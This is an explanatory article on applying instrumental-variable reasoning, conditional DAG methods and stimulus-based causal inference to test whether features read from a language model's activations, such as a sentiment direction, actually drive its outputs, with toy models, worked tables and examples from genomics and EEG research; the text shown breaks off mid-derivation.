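# Instrumental variables and causal direction in neural networks: testing whether internal features drive outputs

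## The question and the idea of an instrument

An instrumental variable, or instrument, helps a researcher measure how strongly one thing causes another when something unmeasured influences both. For example, patients who take a new drug may recover faster than those who don't partly because healthier patients are more willing to take it. If living near the only clinic that offers the drug makes patients more likely to take it, and distance affects recovery in no other way, the researcher can compare recovery in near and far patients and use the difference to estimate the drug's effect. Economists have long used this method, and *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* (Lousdal, 2018) explains it to epidemiologists with similar examples.

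Researchers can try the same reasoning on a neural network. They can measure quantities inside the network, some of which predict its output well. Such a quantity may help produce the output, or both may simply follow from the input. A controlled edit to the input, such as swapping one word of a prompt, might serve the same purpose as distance to the clinic in the medical case. Whether this works depends on how information travels through the network.

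### Features and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. It does this in stages called layers, and the numbers it computes on the way are its activations. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each token position has its own long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next, with a rescaling operation left out, in this form:

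h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Since layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all layers up to that point.

Here, a feature is a quantity read from these activations. The usual example is a projection, the dot product u·h of a fixed direction u with the residual stream h at one layer and one token position. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive, but using that definition here would assume the answer to whether features drive outputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a looser, purely geometric definition and leave open whether a feature means or does anything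 until there is further evidence.

Researchers often find the direction u with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property of the text from the activations. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that separates positive from negative sentiment. They made film reviews by filling a template with positive or negative words from a pool of 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. Five methods, one of them a probe, gave similar directions on these reviews. They also added "Overall the movie was very" to real reviews and measured the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad".

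The running example is a variant of the set-up used by Tigges and colleagues. The input edit Z swaps one word in a product review, such as "sturdy" for "flimsy". The feature A is the sentiment readout at some middle layer. The output Y is the model's preference for "good" over "bad". The context C is the rest of the review. When Tigges and colleagues overwrote the sentiment value directly, a technique called activation patching, the output changed, so the feature has some effect in the models they studied. Sentiment is therefore a fair test case, because a method that infers causes from input edits should detect that effect.

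A feature that predicts an output need not cause it. A probe may have picked up something that merely tends to accompany the property, and Barez and colleagues point out that even if it has found the property, the later layers may never use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a truthfulness probe in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few components from a large stock. They ranked the components by how closely each lines up with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to each. The top hundred of the two lists had twelve components in common. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that ranked high only on the probe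 list flipped 6 percent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. When they ranked on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12 percent against 8.5. The components that ranked high only on the probe list therefore have some effect on the answers, but alignment with the probe is a poor guide to which components the model uses.

Activations can also affect a model's output when the information in them is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in vision models that count objects. Replacing the object tokens' activations in the middle layers changed predictions, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing their activations no longer changed the prediction.

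Joshi and colleagues explain why in causal terms. A probe measures an association, and if a feature and an output are associated, another concept encoded in earlier layers could explain this equally well by driving both. In the review, a sentence such as "I sent it back after two days" lowers the sentiment readout. It may also lower the preference for "good" by a separate route if the last token attends directly to that sentence. A and Y would then rise and fall together across many reviews even if no later layer used A.

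### Causal graphs, common causes and colliders

A causal graph draws each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow, with no loops. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives an example with income, diet, exercise and body weight. Income affects both diet and exercise, so it is their common cause, or confounder. People who exercise more will therefore tend to eat better, even if neither habit influences the other. In that case, the association disappears among people with the same income. Diet and exercise are then conditionally independent given income, which means that once income is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

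A common cause can reverse an apparent effect as well as exaggerate it. Glymour retells a 1986 comparison of two kidney stone treatments in which the newer one cleared 82.6 percent of stones and open surgery cleared 78.0 percent. But surgery did better on both small stones (93.1 against 86.7 percent) and large ones (73.0 against 68.8 percent). Doctors had tended to give the newer treatment to patients with small stones, which are easier to clear.

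Unlike income, weight is a collider in Glymour's graph because diet and exercise both affect it. Comparing only people of equal weight therefore creates an association between diet and exercise that was not there before. Someone who never exercises but weighs no more than a runner probably eats less. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) sets out the general rules, called d-separation. Association flows along a path in the graph unless something blocks it. Conditioning on a common cause or on a middle link in a chain blocks the path. A collider blocks its path unless we condition on it or on anything it causes.

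In the review example, arrows run from Z to A, from C to A and from C to Y. The question is whether an arrow also runs from A to Y. There may also be a route from Z to Y that avoids A. The bypass is the set of all routes from input to output that avoid the feature. The context C is a common cause of A and Y, and A is a collider of Z and C.

The usual way to deal with a common cause is to hold it fixed. In a network, that means holding the rest of the prompt fixed, but then A does not vary, because the same prompt always produces the same activations. We therefore need a way to change A without changing C, which the word swap provides.

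### Three conditions

Zou, Li and Lin (2025), in *Semiparametric Causal Discovery and Inference with Invalid Instruments*, call the variables whose causal relations are in question primary variables, and the outside variables that act on them secondary variables. Here A and Y are primary and Z is secondary. A secondary variable counts as an instrument for the effect of A on Y if it meets three conditions:

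- Relevance: the edit Z changes the feature A.
- Exogeneity: neither A nor Y causes Z, and Z is independent of their common causes C.
- Exclusion: Z changes Y only through A.

Textbooks use different names for exogeneity, commonly "independence" and "exchangeability". The standard example of a good instrument is a coin toss that assigns patients to treatments in a drug trial where some do not take what they are given. Lousdal explains that the assignment influences who takes the drug, the toss is unrelated to patients' health, and double blinding prevents patients and doctors from changing their behavior based on the assignment.

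A researcher who tosses a coin to decide between "sturdy" and "flimsy" gets exogeneity the same way, and can check relevance by looking at A. But there is no counterpart to blinding, because the swapped word can affect later layers without passing through the sentiment readout. The residual stream still contains what the token put there at the start, and attention can carry it to the last position. Exclusion is therefore the condition most in doubt. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* notes that only relevance can be checked empirically, while exogeneity and exclusion need an argument about how the system works.

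### The Wald ratio

A small linear model shows what the conditions buy:

A = Z + C

Y = bA + gZ + kC

Z and C are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The number b is the feature's effect on the output, g is the edit's effect through the bypass, and k is the context's effect that does not go through the feature. Exclusion holds when g = 0.

The slope from a plain regression of Y on A is their covariance, 2b + g + k, divided by the variance of A, which is 2. This simplifies to b + (g + k)/2. With b = 0.5, g = 0 and k = 1, the slope is 1.0, twice the true effect.

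To use the instrument, take the covariance of Y with Z instead:

Cov(Y, Z) = b·Cov(A, Z) + g·Var(Z) + k·Cov(C, Z)

Exogeneity makes the last term zero. Exclusion removes the middle term. Relevance means that Cov(A, Z) is not zero, so one can divide by it:

b = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(A, Z)

This is the Wald ratio. When Z has only two values, the ratio equals the difference in average Y between them divided by the difference in average A. This is the change the edit causes in the output divided by the change it causes in the feature. In the toy model, Cov(A, Z) and Var(Z) both equal 1, so the ratio is b + g. When g = 0, the ratio is 0.5, which is the correct answer.

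We can check the arithmetic with four equally common reviews. Let Z be +1 for the positive word and −1 for the negative one, and let C be +1 if the rest of the review is friendly and −1 if it is hostile.

| Word (Z) | Rest of review (C) | Feature (A = Z + C) | Output (Y = 0.5A + C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The best straight line through the four pairs of A and Y has slope 1. Going from the negative word to the positive one raises average A from −1 to 1 and average Y from −0.5 to 0.5, so the Wald ratio is 0.5. If the feature had no effect (b = 0), the regression slope would still be 0.5, but the Wald ratio would be 0. With b = 0.5 and k = −1, the regression slope is 0, even though the effect is as large as before.

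The two middle rows both have A = 0, yet Y differs between them according to Z, even though exclusion holds. This happens because A is a collider, so among reviews with equal A, a positive word implies a hostile remainder. Exclusion therefore cannot be tested by holding the feature fixed and checking whether the edit still predicts the output. Lousdal's short definition, on which an instrument has no independent association with the outcome once exposure is fixed, suggests this test. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* states the condition more carefully, requiring no association once both A and the unmeasured common causes are fixed.

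Beyond the three conditions, the toy model also assumes that b is the same for every prompt. Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, explain that without some such fourth assumption the data give only an upper and a lower bound on the effect, usually very wide ones. A constant effect is implausible in a network, where a glowing review may leave the preference for "good" little room to rise. If b differs between prompts but Y is linear in A within each, the Wald ratio is a weighted average of the separate effects, with more weight on prompts where the swap moves the feature further. Walker and colleagues note that testing whether there is any effect requires only the three conditions, since the association between instrument and outcome is then a valid test by itself.

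A further difficulty is that a feature can be an aggregate. A sentiment readout, for example, is a single number computed from a whole vector of activations. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) examines instruments for causes of this kind. Effect estimates normally assume that the outcome depends on the value of the cause and not on how the cause came to have it. But two word swaps may raise A equally while changing the rest of the vector in different ways. If later layers respond to those differences, the effect of A on Y has no single value, because it depends on which swap raised A.

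### What "direction" means in a network

In medicine or economics, finding the causal direction usually means deciding whether A causes Y or Y causes A. In a neural network, the architecture rules out one of these directions. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) treats the graph of a network's computations as its causal graph, with the input as the outside variable and the activations and outputs as its consequences. Changing one layer doesn't affect earlier layers, and in a language model, activations at later token positions never influence those at earlier ones. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) likewise requires the source of every causal arrow to come before its destination in the computation.

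Within one forward pass, a single run from prompt to next-token scores, Y comes last, so no arrow can lead from Y to A. If a statistical method finds such an arrow, the result is wrong, which gives researchers a check that few other fields have. The remaining question is whether A causes Y or both follow from the input. Both may well be partly true, since b and k can both differ from zero.

Sometimes the architecture also rules out an arrow from A to Y. A language model computes its next-token scores from the residual stream at the last position, so a sentiment readout taken after the final layer at "sturdy", an earlier word in the review, cannot affect those scores, however well it predicts them. In other cases the architecture allows an arrow from A to Y, but the trained weights may not use the feature. This all holds only within a single forward pass. When a model writes a longer reply,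 each token becomes part of the input for the next, so features and outputs influence each other over the whole reply.

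## How secondary variables can reveal causal direction

Researchers can use the Wald ratio to measure an effect when they already know its direction, but biologists often don't. They may measure twenty proteins in a tumor, find that many rise and fall together, and want to know which ones influence which. Secondary variables can help here too, provided each acts directly on just one known primary variable. *Estimating Causal Structure Using Conditional DAG Models* (Oates, Smith and Mukherjee, 2016) gives conditions under which secondary variables reveal the whole causal graph, including the direction of every arrow. A neural network's architecture already determines most directions, so only part of the method is useful there.

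### Why the primary variables are not enough

Suppose A and Y are normally distributed, with variances 2 and 2.5 and covariance 1. At least three models fit these numbers exactly:

- A causes Y: Y = 0.5A + noise.
- Y causes A: A = 0.4Y + noise.
- Neither causes the other: A = Z_A + noise and Y = 1.25Z_Y + noise, where Z_A and Z_Y each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

With suitable noise variances, all three give the same joint distribution of A and Y, so no amount of data on A and Y alone can distinguish them. Some methods infer direction from pairs of variables, but they rely on non-normal noise or nonlinear relations of a particular form.

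Measuring more primary variables helps only partly. *Causal graphical models in systems genetics* (Chaibub Neto, Keller and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with three traits. T1 may cause T2, which causes T3. The chain may also run the other way, or T2 may cause both T1 and T3. In all three cases, T1 and T3 are associated, and the association disappears once T2 is held fixed.

A genetic variant Q that directly affects only T2 distinguishes the three cases. If T1 affects T2 and T2 affects T3, Q is associated with T3 but not with T1. If the chain runs the other way, Q is associated with T1 but not with T3. If T2 causes both, Q is associated with both. Genetic variants work well for this because inheritance shuffles them at random and traits do not alter them. Chaibub Neto and colleagues proved that graphs with the same independences can be told apart if, for each pair of directly linked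 traits, some variable directly affects one and not the other.

Oates and colleagues point out that this earlier method needs the secondary variables to be independent of one another, which is too strict for many uses. For example, cells regulate the total amounts of their proteins jointly, so those amounts are far from independent. The method Oates and colleagues propose drops this requirement.

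### The conditional DAG

Directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is the technical name for a causal graph without loops. A conditional DAG has primary and secondary variables as its nodes, and Oates and colleagues give it a causal reading under four conditions:

- Each primary variable has its own secondary variable, which directly causes it.
- No secondary variable directly affects any other primary variable.
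- No primary variable directly affects a secondary variable.
- The secondary variables are the only source of confounding among the primary variables.

"Directly" here means the effect remains when the other variables in the graph are held fixed, though unmeasured steps may still lie in between.

The first two conditions correspond to relevance and exclusion, and the ban on arrows from primary to secondary variables is part of exogeneity. The condition on confounding is stricter than any an ordinary instrument must meet. An instrument is useful because it works even when there are hidden common causes, such as the context C in the review example, whereas a conditional DAG rules them out.

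The secondary variables may depend on one another in any way, including by causing each other or sharing hidden causes, as long as none of them completely determines another. Oates and colleagues allow for this with a rule they call c-separation, which amounts to adding one extra node with an arrow to every secondary variable, then applying ordinary d-separation without ever conditioning on that node. An independence follows from the graph only if it would hold however the secondary variables were related. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) similarly proves, in a more general framework, that researchers who care only about the primary variables need not model the relations among the secondary ones, as long as no primary variable causes a secondary one and the two kinds share no hidden causes.

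Two further assumptions connect the graph to the data. Both concern statements of a single form: "Z_A is independent of Y, given Z_Y and some set of other primary variables." Under the partial Markov assumption, every such statement that follows from the graph also holds in the data. Partial faithfulness is the converse, so every such statement that holds in the data follows from the graph. Oates and colleagues call these assumptions partial because they leave the relations among the secondary variables unrestricted. The partial Markov assumption lets one write the joint distribution as

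p(all variables) = p(secondary variables) × the product, over all primary variables, of p(primary variable | its primary causes, its own secondary variable)

Partial faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel. Suppose A raises Y directly by 0.5 per unit and also raises another feature B, which lowers Y by the same amount. Z_A is then independent of Y given Z_Y, even though A is a direct cause of Y.

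### The theorem and the rule for a missing arrow

Oates and colleagues prove that, under both assumptions, joint data on the primary and secondary variables identify the graph among the primary variables, while data on the primary variables alone do not. The three models of A and Y above illustrate why the primary variables alone are not enough. An association between two primary variables may come from an arrow in either direction, or from related secondary variables with no arrow between the primary ones.

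The positive half follows from a rule for when an arrow is absent:

A has no arrow to Y if and only if Z_A is independent of Y given Z_Y and some set S of other primary variables.

To see why, suppose first that the arrow from A to Y exists. Association then flows along the chain from Z_A to A to Y. Only conditioning on A would block this chain, and S does not contain A, so no choice of S makes Z_A and Y independent.

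Now suppose there is no arrow. Let S be all the primary causes of Y. Together with Z_Y, these are all of Y's direct causes in the graph. Once they are fixed, only a variable that Y affects could help predict Y further. Y does not affect Z_A, because primary variables never affect secondary ones. This S therefore makes Z_A and Y independent.

The two assumptions let a researcher apply the rule about the graph to data. With enough data, the researcher could check every ordered pair of primary variables this way and recover the full graph.

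The published proof differs slightly, and one of its steps holds only in simple cases. That step assumes that Z_Y is independent of A given Z_A whenever A causes Y, which is true when there are only two primary variables. But if another primary variable B causes A, Z_Y may be related to Z_B, which affects A through B. The rule above avoids this problem because S can include B, so the theorem still holds.

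The set S also lets the method distinguish direct from indirect effects. If A affects Y only through B, then Z_A predicts Y given Z_Y, but not once B is also fixed. The rule therefore correctly draws no direct arrow from A to Y.

Hidden common causes can make this last step fail. If an unmeasured variable U affects both B and Y, then B is a collider of A and U, so fixing B associates Z_A with U, and through U with Y. The method would then produce a direct arrow from A to Y that does not exist. With only two primary variables, there is no B to fix, and a hidden common cause of A and Y causes no error as long as it is unrelated to the secondary variables.

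### A case with two variables

Take the following model, in which A causes Y:

A = Z_A + e1

Y = 0.5A + Z_Y + e2

The noise terms e1 and e2 are independent of each other and of the secondary variables. Let Z_A and Z_Y have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = 0.5Z_A + Z_Y + 0.5e1 + e2

If A causes Y, Z_A should predict Y given Z_Y. It does, with a coefficient of 0.5 in a regression of Y on both secondary variables. If Y causes A, Z_Y should predict A given Z_A. In a regression of A on both secondary variables, Z_A has a coefficient of 1 and Z_Y has a coefficient of 0, so Z_Y does not predict A. Together, these results show that A causes Y.

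Both regressions need to include both secondary variables. Z_Y and A have a covariance of 0.6, so Z_Y alone predicts A, but only because it is correlated with Z_A. A researcher who left Z_A out of the reverse test would wrongly conclude that Y affects A. With both variables included, the coefficients are the same however strongly Z_A and Z_Y are correlated, unless the correlation is perfect.

Each possible graph gives its own pattern of results:

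| True graph | Forward test: Z_A predicts Y given Z_Y | Reverse test: Z_Y predicts A given Z_A |
|---|---|---|
| A causes Y | Yes | No |
| Y causes A | No | Yes |
| Neither causes the other | No | No |

If both tests come out positive, at least one condition has failed, since a graph without loops cannot have arrows both ways.

Oates and colleagues set out to find causal arrows, but they note that a secondary variable can also give the size and sign of an effect. Here, dividing Z_A's coefficient in the regression for Y (0.5) by its coefficient in the regression for A (1) gives the Wald ratio with Z_Y held fixed, which equals the true effect of 0.5.

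### Simulations

Checking every pair against every possible set S is slow and unreliable with limited data. Oates and colleagues instead score each candidate graph. They measure how well a linear model predicts each primary variable from its own secondary variable and a proposed set of primary causes, and they penalize larger sets. An optimization program then finds the loop-free graph with the best total score. Oates and colleagues prove that the probability of recovering the true graph approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided the score reliably favors adding true arrows and omitting false ones.

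They tested this on data simulated from linear models with normal noise, using ten datasets for each setting. They compared it with one method that used only the primary variables and another that used all the variables, but without information about which were secondary or which arrows were already known. They measured error by counting the differences between the estimated and true graphs, including arrows that point the wrong way.

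With 15 primary variables, 1,000 samples and independent secondary variables, the conditional DAG method made 0.8 errors on average, compared with 6.3 for the method using only primary variables and 8.2 for the one treating all variables alike. When the secondary variables were strongly dependent, the conditional DAG method made 0.7 errors, the primary-only method made 17, and the method treating all variables alike made 9.1. Dependence among the secondary variables creates associations among the primary ones, which leads to errors in a method that doesn't use the secondary variables.

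The method that treated all variables alike had the same data as the conditional DAG method, so the difference between them comes from knowing which arrows exist and which cannot. Oates and colleagues explain in their 2014 preprint that the unconstrained method loses precision because it has to search a much wider class of models. Knowing about the arrows helped little in very small samples. With 15 variables, ten samples and independent secondary variables, all three methods made 14 or 15 errors.

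These simulations satisfied the method's conditions, so Oates and colleagues also ran tests that broke them. In one test, they violated exclusion by adding direct effects from secondary variables to other primary variables. The method still worked well when a moderate share of the arrows had such an added effect, but its accuracy fell as that share grew, until it did no better than its rivals. In two other tests, they weakened or removed links between primary variables and their own secondary variables. The method tolerated weak links and a few missing ones, but it too failed when they removed every link.

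The test with added direct effects is milder than it may seem. Oates and colleagues added a direct effect from A's secondary variable to Y only where A already caused Y, so an arrow from A to Y was still the correct answer. In a neural network, the main worry is a direct effect where A does not cause Y at all. To see the difference, replace the second equation of the two-variable case with

Y = 0.5Z_A + Z_Y + e2

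A now has no effect on Y, but Z_A still predicts Y given Z_Y, with the same coefficient of 0.5. The forward test gives a false positive, and more data would only make it look more certain.

### A protein example

Oates and colleagues applied the method to tumor measurements from 3,467 patients in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of cancer data. Cells switch many proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group to them, a process called phosphorylation. The primary variables were the amounts of 24 phosphorylated proteins, and the secondary variables were the total amounts of the same proteins. When a cell has more of a protein in total, it has more available to phosphorylate.

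Two of the proteins, CHK1 and CHK2, illustrate the forward and reverse tests with real data. Their phosphorylated forms were only weakly correlated in most of the eight cancer types. But after the researchers adjusted for total CHK2, total CHK1 was strongly correlated with phosphorylated CHK2 in all eight. Total CHK2 had almost no correlation with phosphorylated CHK1 after adjustment for total CHK1. If the conditions hold, phosphorylated CHK1 affects phosphorylated CHK2, perhaps through other proteins, and not the other way round.

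The full graph for the largest group of tumors contained several well-known links, such as the one from MEK to MAPK, pointing in the expected direction. The method that used only primary variables reversed some of these links. This is encouraging, but Oates and colleagues did not attempt a full check of the graph against biology. The CHK1 result also depends on the exclusion assumption that total CHK1 affects the phosphorylation of CHK2 only through phosphorylated CHK1. If there were another route, the correlations could look the same.

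How researchers choose secondary variables can make such a violation more likely. *Diffusion-Driven High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (2025) uses the same kind of pairing to study Alzheimer's disease. It has 24 primary variables (23 genes and the disease itself), each with one genetic variant as its instrument. For each gene, the instrument is the variant most strongly associated with the disease among those sufficiently associated with the gene. This rule favors strong instruments, but also variants that affect the disease by a route other than the gene. A researcher who searched for the word swap with the largest effect on a model's output would run the same risk.

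### The conditions in a neural network

Interpretability researchers seldom list the conditions that their causal claims depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in a position paper arguing that they should, audited ten papers from the field, and none had a section devoted to such assumptions. The sample was small and they did not choose it at random. For the conditional DAG, the list is short enough to put in a table, with the sentiment feature as A, the preference for "good" over "bad" as Y, and a word swap as Z_A:

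| Condition | Counterpart in the network | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each primary variable has its own secondary cause | The word swap changes the feature, and something else changes the output | Usually, and the researcher can measure it |
| No secondary variable directly affects another primary one | The word swap changes the output only through the feature | Often not, because of the bypass |
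| No primary variable affects a secondary one | Neither the feature nor the output influences the choice of edit | Yes in one forward pass, if the researcher fixes the edit beforehand |
| The secondary variables are the only confounders | Nothing else in the prompt affects both feature and output | No, if the rest of the prompt varies |
| Partial faithfulness | The feature's effects along different routes do not cancel | Uncertain, because later layers can compensate |

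*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that exclusion is a problem because the residual stream carries information around every component.

The condition on confounding fails because of where the noise comes from. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network as a chain of functions:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

X is a randomly drawn input, and H1 and H2 are activations. Nothing inside the network is random, so the terms e1 and e2 in the two-variable case must also come from the input. In the review example, both come from the rest of the review, so they are usually related, but the conditional DAG requires them to be independent.

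With a single feature and a randomized word swap, this failure does little damage. Let C stand for the rest of the review, and replace e1 by C and e2 by kC. The output becomes

Y = 0.5Z_A + Z_Y + (0.5 + k)C

Z_A still has a coefficient of 0.5, because the coin toss that chose the word is unrelated to C. But a researcher who wants to know whether A affects Y directly or only through a later feature B also has to account for C. C affects both B and Y, like the hidden cause U described earlier, so holding B fixed can create a false arrow from A to Y.

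Partial faithfulness is harder to judge. Vaidyanathan and colleagues discuss a known case in the language model GPT-2 small, where the task is to complete a sentence with the right name. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, copy the name to the output. When researchers disable these heads, backup heads take over. This shows that a component can matter even when changing it barely affects the output, although a word swap might not trigger the same response as disabling parts of the model. Compensation would have to be exact for the forward test to miss a real effect completely, but partial compensation would make the effect smaller and harder to detect.

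### Why only the forward test is informative

The reverse test needs a secondary variable for the output, Z_Y. A simple choice is a bias that the researcher adds to the final logit for "good". The bias directly affects Y, the researcher can choose it at random, and it satisfies every condition that the conditional DAG places on Z_Y.

But the bias cannot affect the feature, because the model computes the sentiment readout at a middle layer, before it adds the bias at the end. A has the same value whether the researcher adds 0, 1 or 5 to the logit.

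The reverse test therefore comes out negative for every feature in a network, whether or not that feature affects the output. In the protein data, the test could have come out either way, so the near-zero correlation between total CHK2 and phosphorylated CHK1 was evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing findings from a trained network with those from the same analysis of a network with random weights. The reverse test would be negative in both, so it cannot reveal anything the model has learned.

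Editing the prompt does not make the reverse test informative about causal direction. An edit after the token where the researcher reads the feature cannot affect the feature either, since later tokens never influence earlier ones. An edit at or before that token can affect the feature, so the reverse test may come out positive. But Y comes last and cannot be the reason, so the edit must be reaching A without going through Y, which violates exclusion. In a network, a positive reverse test therefore shows only that the edit was badly chosen.

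The same ordering applies between features. A feature at layer 10 may affect one at layer 20, but not the reverse, and two features at the same layer cannot affect each other. The conditional DAG's ability to find the direction of an arrow is therefore mostly redundant within a forward pass, but its rule for deciding which of the permitted arrows exist is still useful.

For one feature and one output, only the forward test is needed, because the architecture rules out the row in the table of possible graphs where Y causes A, and the forward test separates the other two. If the researcher also leaves the logit bias at zero, there is no Z_Y to adjust for, and the test checks whether a randomized edit that changes the feature also changes the output. Zou and colleagues note that the conditional DAG method needs a known valid instrument for every primary variable, and they and others have developed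 methods that tolerate some invalid instruments. A single edit has no other instruments to be compared with, so it must affect the output only through the feature for a positive result to be evidence that the feature affects the output.

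## Testing a feature with one randomized input edit

A randomized edit that changes both a feature and the output may reach the output through the feature or through the bypass. Neuroscientists have the same problem when a picture changes activity in two parts of the brain and they want to know whether one part influences the other. Grosse-Wentrup, Janzing and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of causal relations in neuroimaging data with latent confounders*, proposed a test they call stimulus-based causal inference. It needs only one randomized stimulus, and it replaces the exclusion assumption with a check on the data.

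### Three conditions and five graphs

Let Z be the stimulus, A the activity in one brain region and Y the activity in another. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, A causes Y if three conditions hold:

- Z predicts A.
- Z predicts Y.
- Z is independent of Y given A.

Z can still predict Y at fixed A even when exclusion holds, as in the example of the four reviews. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues therefore draw a conclusion only when Z and Y are independent at fixed A.

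The proof goes through the possible graphs. The researcher chooses Z at random before measuring A and Y, so brain activity cannot cause Z or share a cause with it. If Z predicts A and Y, it must cause both, perhaps through intermediate steps. Five loop-free graphs of the three variables allow this:

| Graph | Does A cause Y? | Is Z independent of Y given A? |
|---|---|---|
| Z → A → Y | Yes | Yes |
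| Z → Y → A | No | No |
| Z → A, Z → Y | No | No |
| Z → A, Z → Y, A → Y | Yes | No |
| Z → A, Z → Y, Y → A | No | No |

Every graph except the chain Z → A → Y has a direct arrow from Z to Y, which fixing A cannot block, so only the chain meets all three conditions. A also causes Y in the fourth graph, so the test can miss a real effect. In a neural network, Y cannot affect A, so only the chain and the two other graphs without an arrow from Y to A are possible.

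The argument extends to graphs with hidden variables. If Z is independent of Y given A, faithfulness implies that A blocks every path between them. Since Z causes Y, at least one chain of arrows leads from Z to Y. A must lie on that chain, and the rest of the chain leads from A to Y.

### The algorithm

The condition that Z is independent of Y given A is the hardest to test, because reliable general tests of conditional independence are scarce. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues avoid them by subtracting some function f(A) from Y. If what remains is independent of Z and A taken together, then Z is independent of Y given A. They show this with mutual information, written I, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent:

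I(Z; Y | A) = I(Z; Y − f(A) | A) = I(Y − f(A); (Z, A)) − I(Y − f(A); A)

The first step holds because f(A) is constant once A is fixed, and subtracting a constant does not change mutual information. The second step is the chain rule for mutual information. If the remainder is independent of Z and A together, both terms on the right are zero, so the left side is zero too.

A single function that works is enough, and the algorithm tries only straight lines:

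1. Feature test: compute the correlation between Z and A. Shuffle the values of A across trials 10,000 times, and count how often the shuffled correlation is larger in absolute value than the real one. This share is the p-value, and it must be below 0.01.
2. Output test: do the same for Z and Y, with the same threshold.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts Y from A, and keep the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y.
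4. Residual test: measure the dependence between the residuals and the pair (Z, A), and compare it with 10,000 shuffles of the residuals. Accept independence if the p-value is above 0.25.

If the data pass all three tests, the researcher concludes that A causes Y.

The residual test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of dependence that is large when trials with similar residuals also tend to have similar values of Z and A. A simple correlation test would miss any dependence on A, because fitting a line always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with A, though they can still depend on it.

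The threshold of 0.25 is unusually high because the conclusion depends on accepting independence, which is easy to do by mistake when data are few or noisy. For the same reason, the procedure as a whole has no p-value, so Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues estimated its error rates by simulation.

### Simulations and a brain study

They simulated all five graphs with a model of the electrical activity of small columns of brain cells. They varied the strength of the stimulus, drew between 10 and 100 trials for each of its two values, and repeated each draw 500 times. With at least 30 trials per value and an acceptance threshold of 0.1 or more, the algorithm wrongly detected an effect of A on Y in fewer than 2 percent of runs. For the recommended thresholds, they estimate that the algorithm has an error rate below 1.5 percent and detects up to 90 percent of true chains (its power). Power was much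 lower when correlations were weak and trials were few.

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues call the error rate a false discovery rate, but it is the share of cases without an effect in which the test gives a false alarm. A researcher who screens many features needs to know how many of the positive results are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 features affect the output. With a power of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent, the test would pick out 9 of those features and about 15 that have no effect. The simulated graphs also had no hidden common causes, so only the proof supports the claim that the method is robust to them.

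The same researchers then applied the test to EEG, recordings of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. Three volunteers learned to control the strength of fast brain waves (55 to 85 cycles per second) in the right superior parietal cortex, near the top and back of the head. They watched a ball on a screen that rose and fell with the strength of these waves. The stimulus Z was the instruction to move the ball up or down. The analysis covered two sessions of 60 one-minute trials per volunteer. The researchers expected to find an effect in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, because earlier experiments had changed activity there by magnetically stimulating the network that includes the parietal region.

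The test was positive for 4,674 of 15,028 points on the cortex, or 31.1 percent, most prominently in the medial prefrontal cortex. When the supposed cause and effect were swapped, it was positive for only 9 points, or 0.06 percent. The residual test could therefore reject independence with this amount of data, since a test too weak to do so would have passed in both directions.

However, the imbalance could also arise because each electrode picks up a blend of signals from many places. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) warns that this mixing disrupts conditional independences. Weichwald, Grosse-Wentrup and Gretton (2016), in *MERLiN*, give an example in which the stimulus affects a source C1, C1 affects C2, and a third source C3 is unconnected to the rest. The sum C1 + C3 passes the test for an effect of C1, although it is only C1 with an unrelated signal added. If some of the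 parietal signal leaked into the estimates for other points, those points would pass in the expected direction and fail in reverse, as the study found. But leakage probably doesn't explain everything, because the positive results were most prominent in a distant region that the researchers had named in advance.

In a language model, researchers can read activations exactly, but features can overlap. If one readout contains another from the same layer plus an unrelated signal, the test will wrongly classify the first as an effect of the second. Weichwald and colleagues reduce this risk by searching only for directions perpendicular to the known cause's direction.

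### Why a common cause prevents a verdict

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues describe the ability to control for any hidden confounder as the method's main strength. This means that a hidden common cause should not produce a false positive. It usually does prevent a true positive, as the toy model shows:

A = Z + C

Y = bA + gZ + kC

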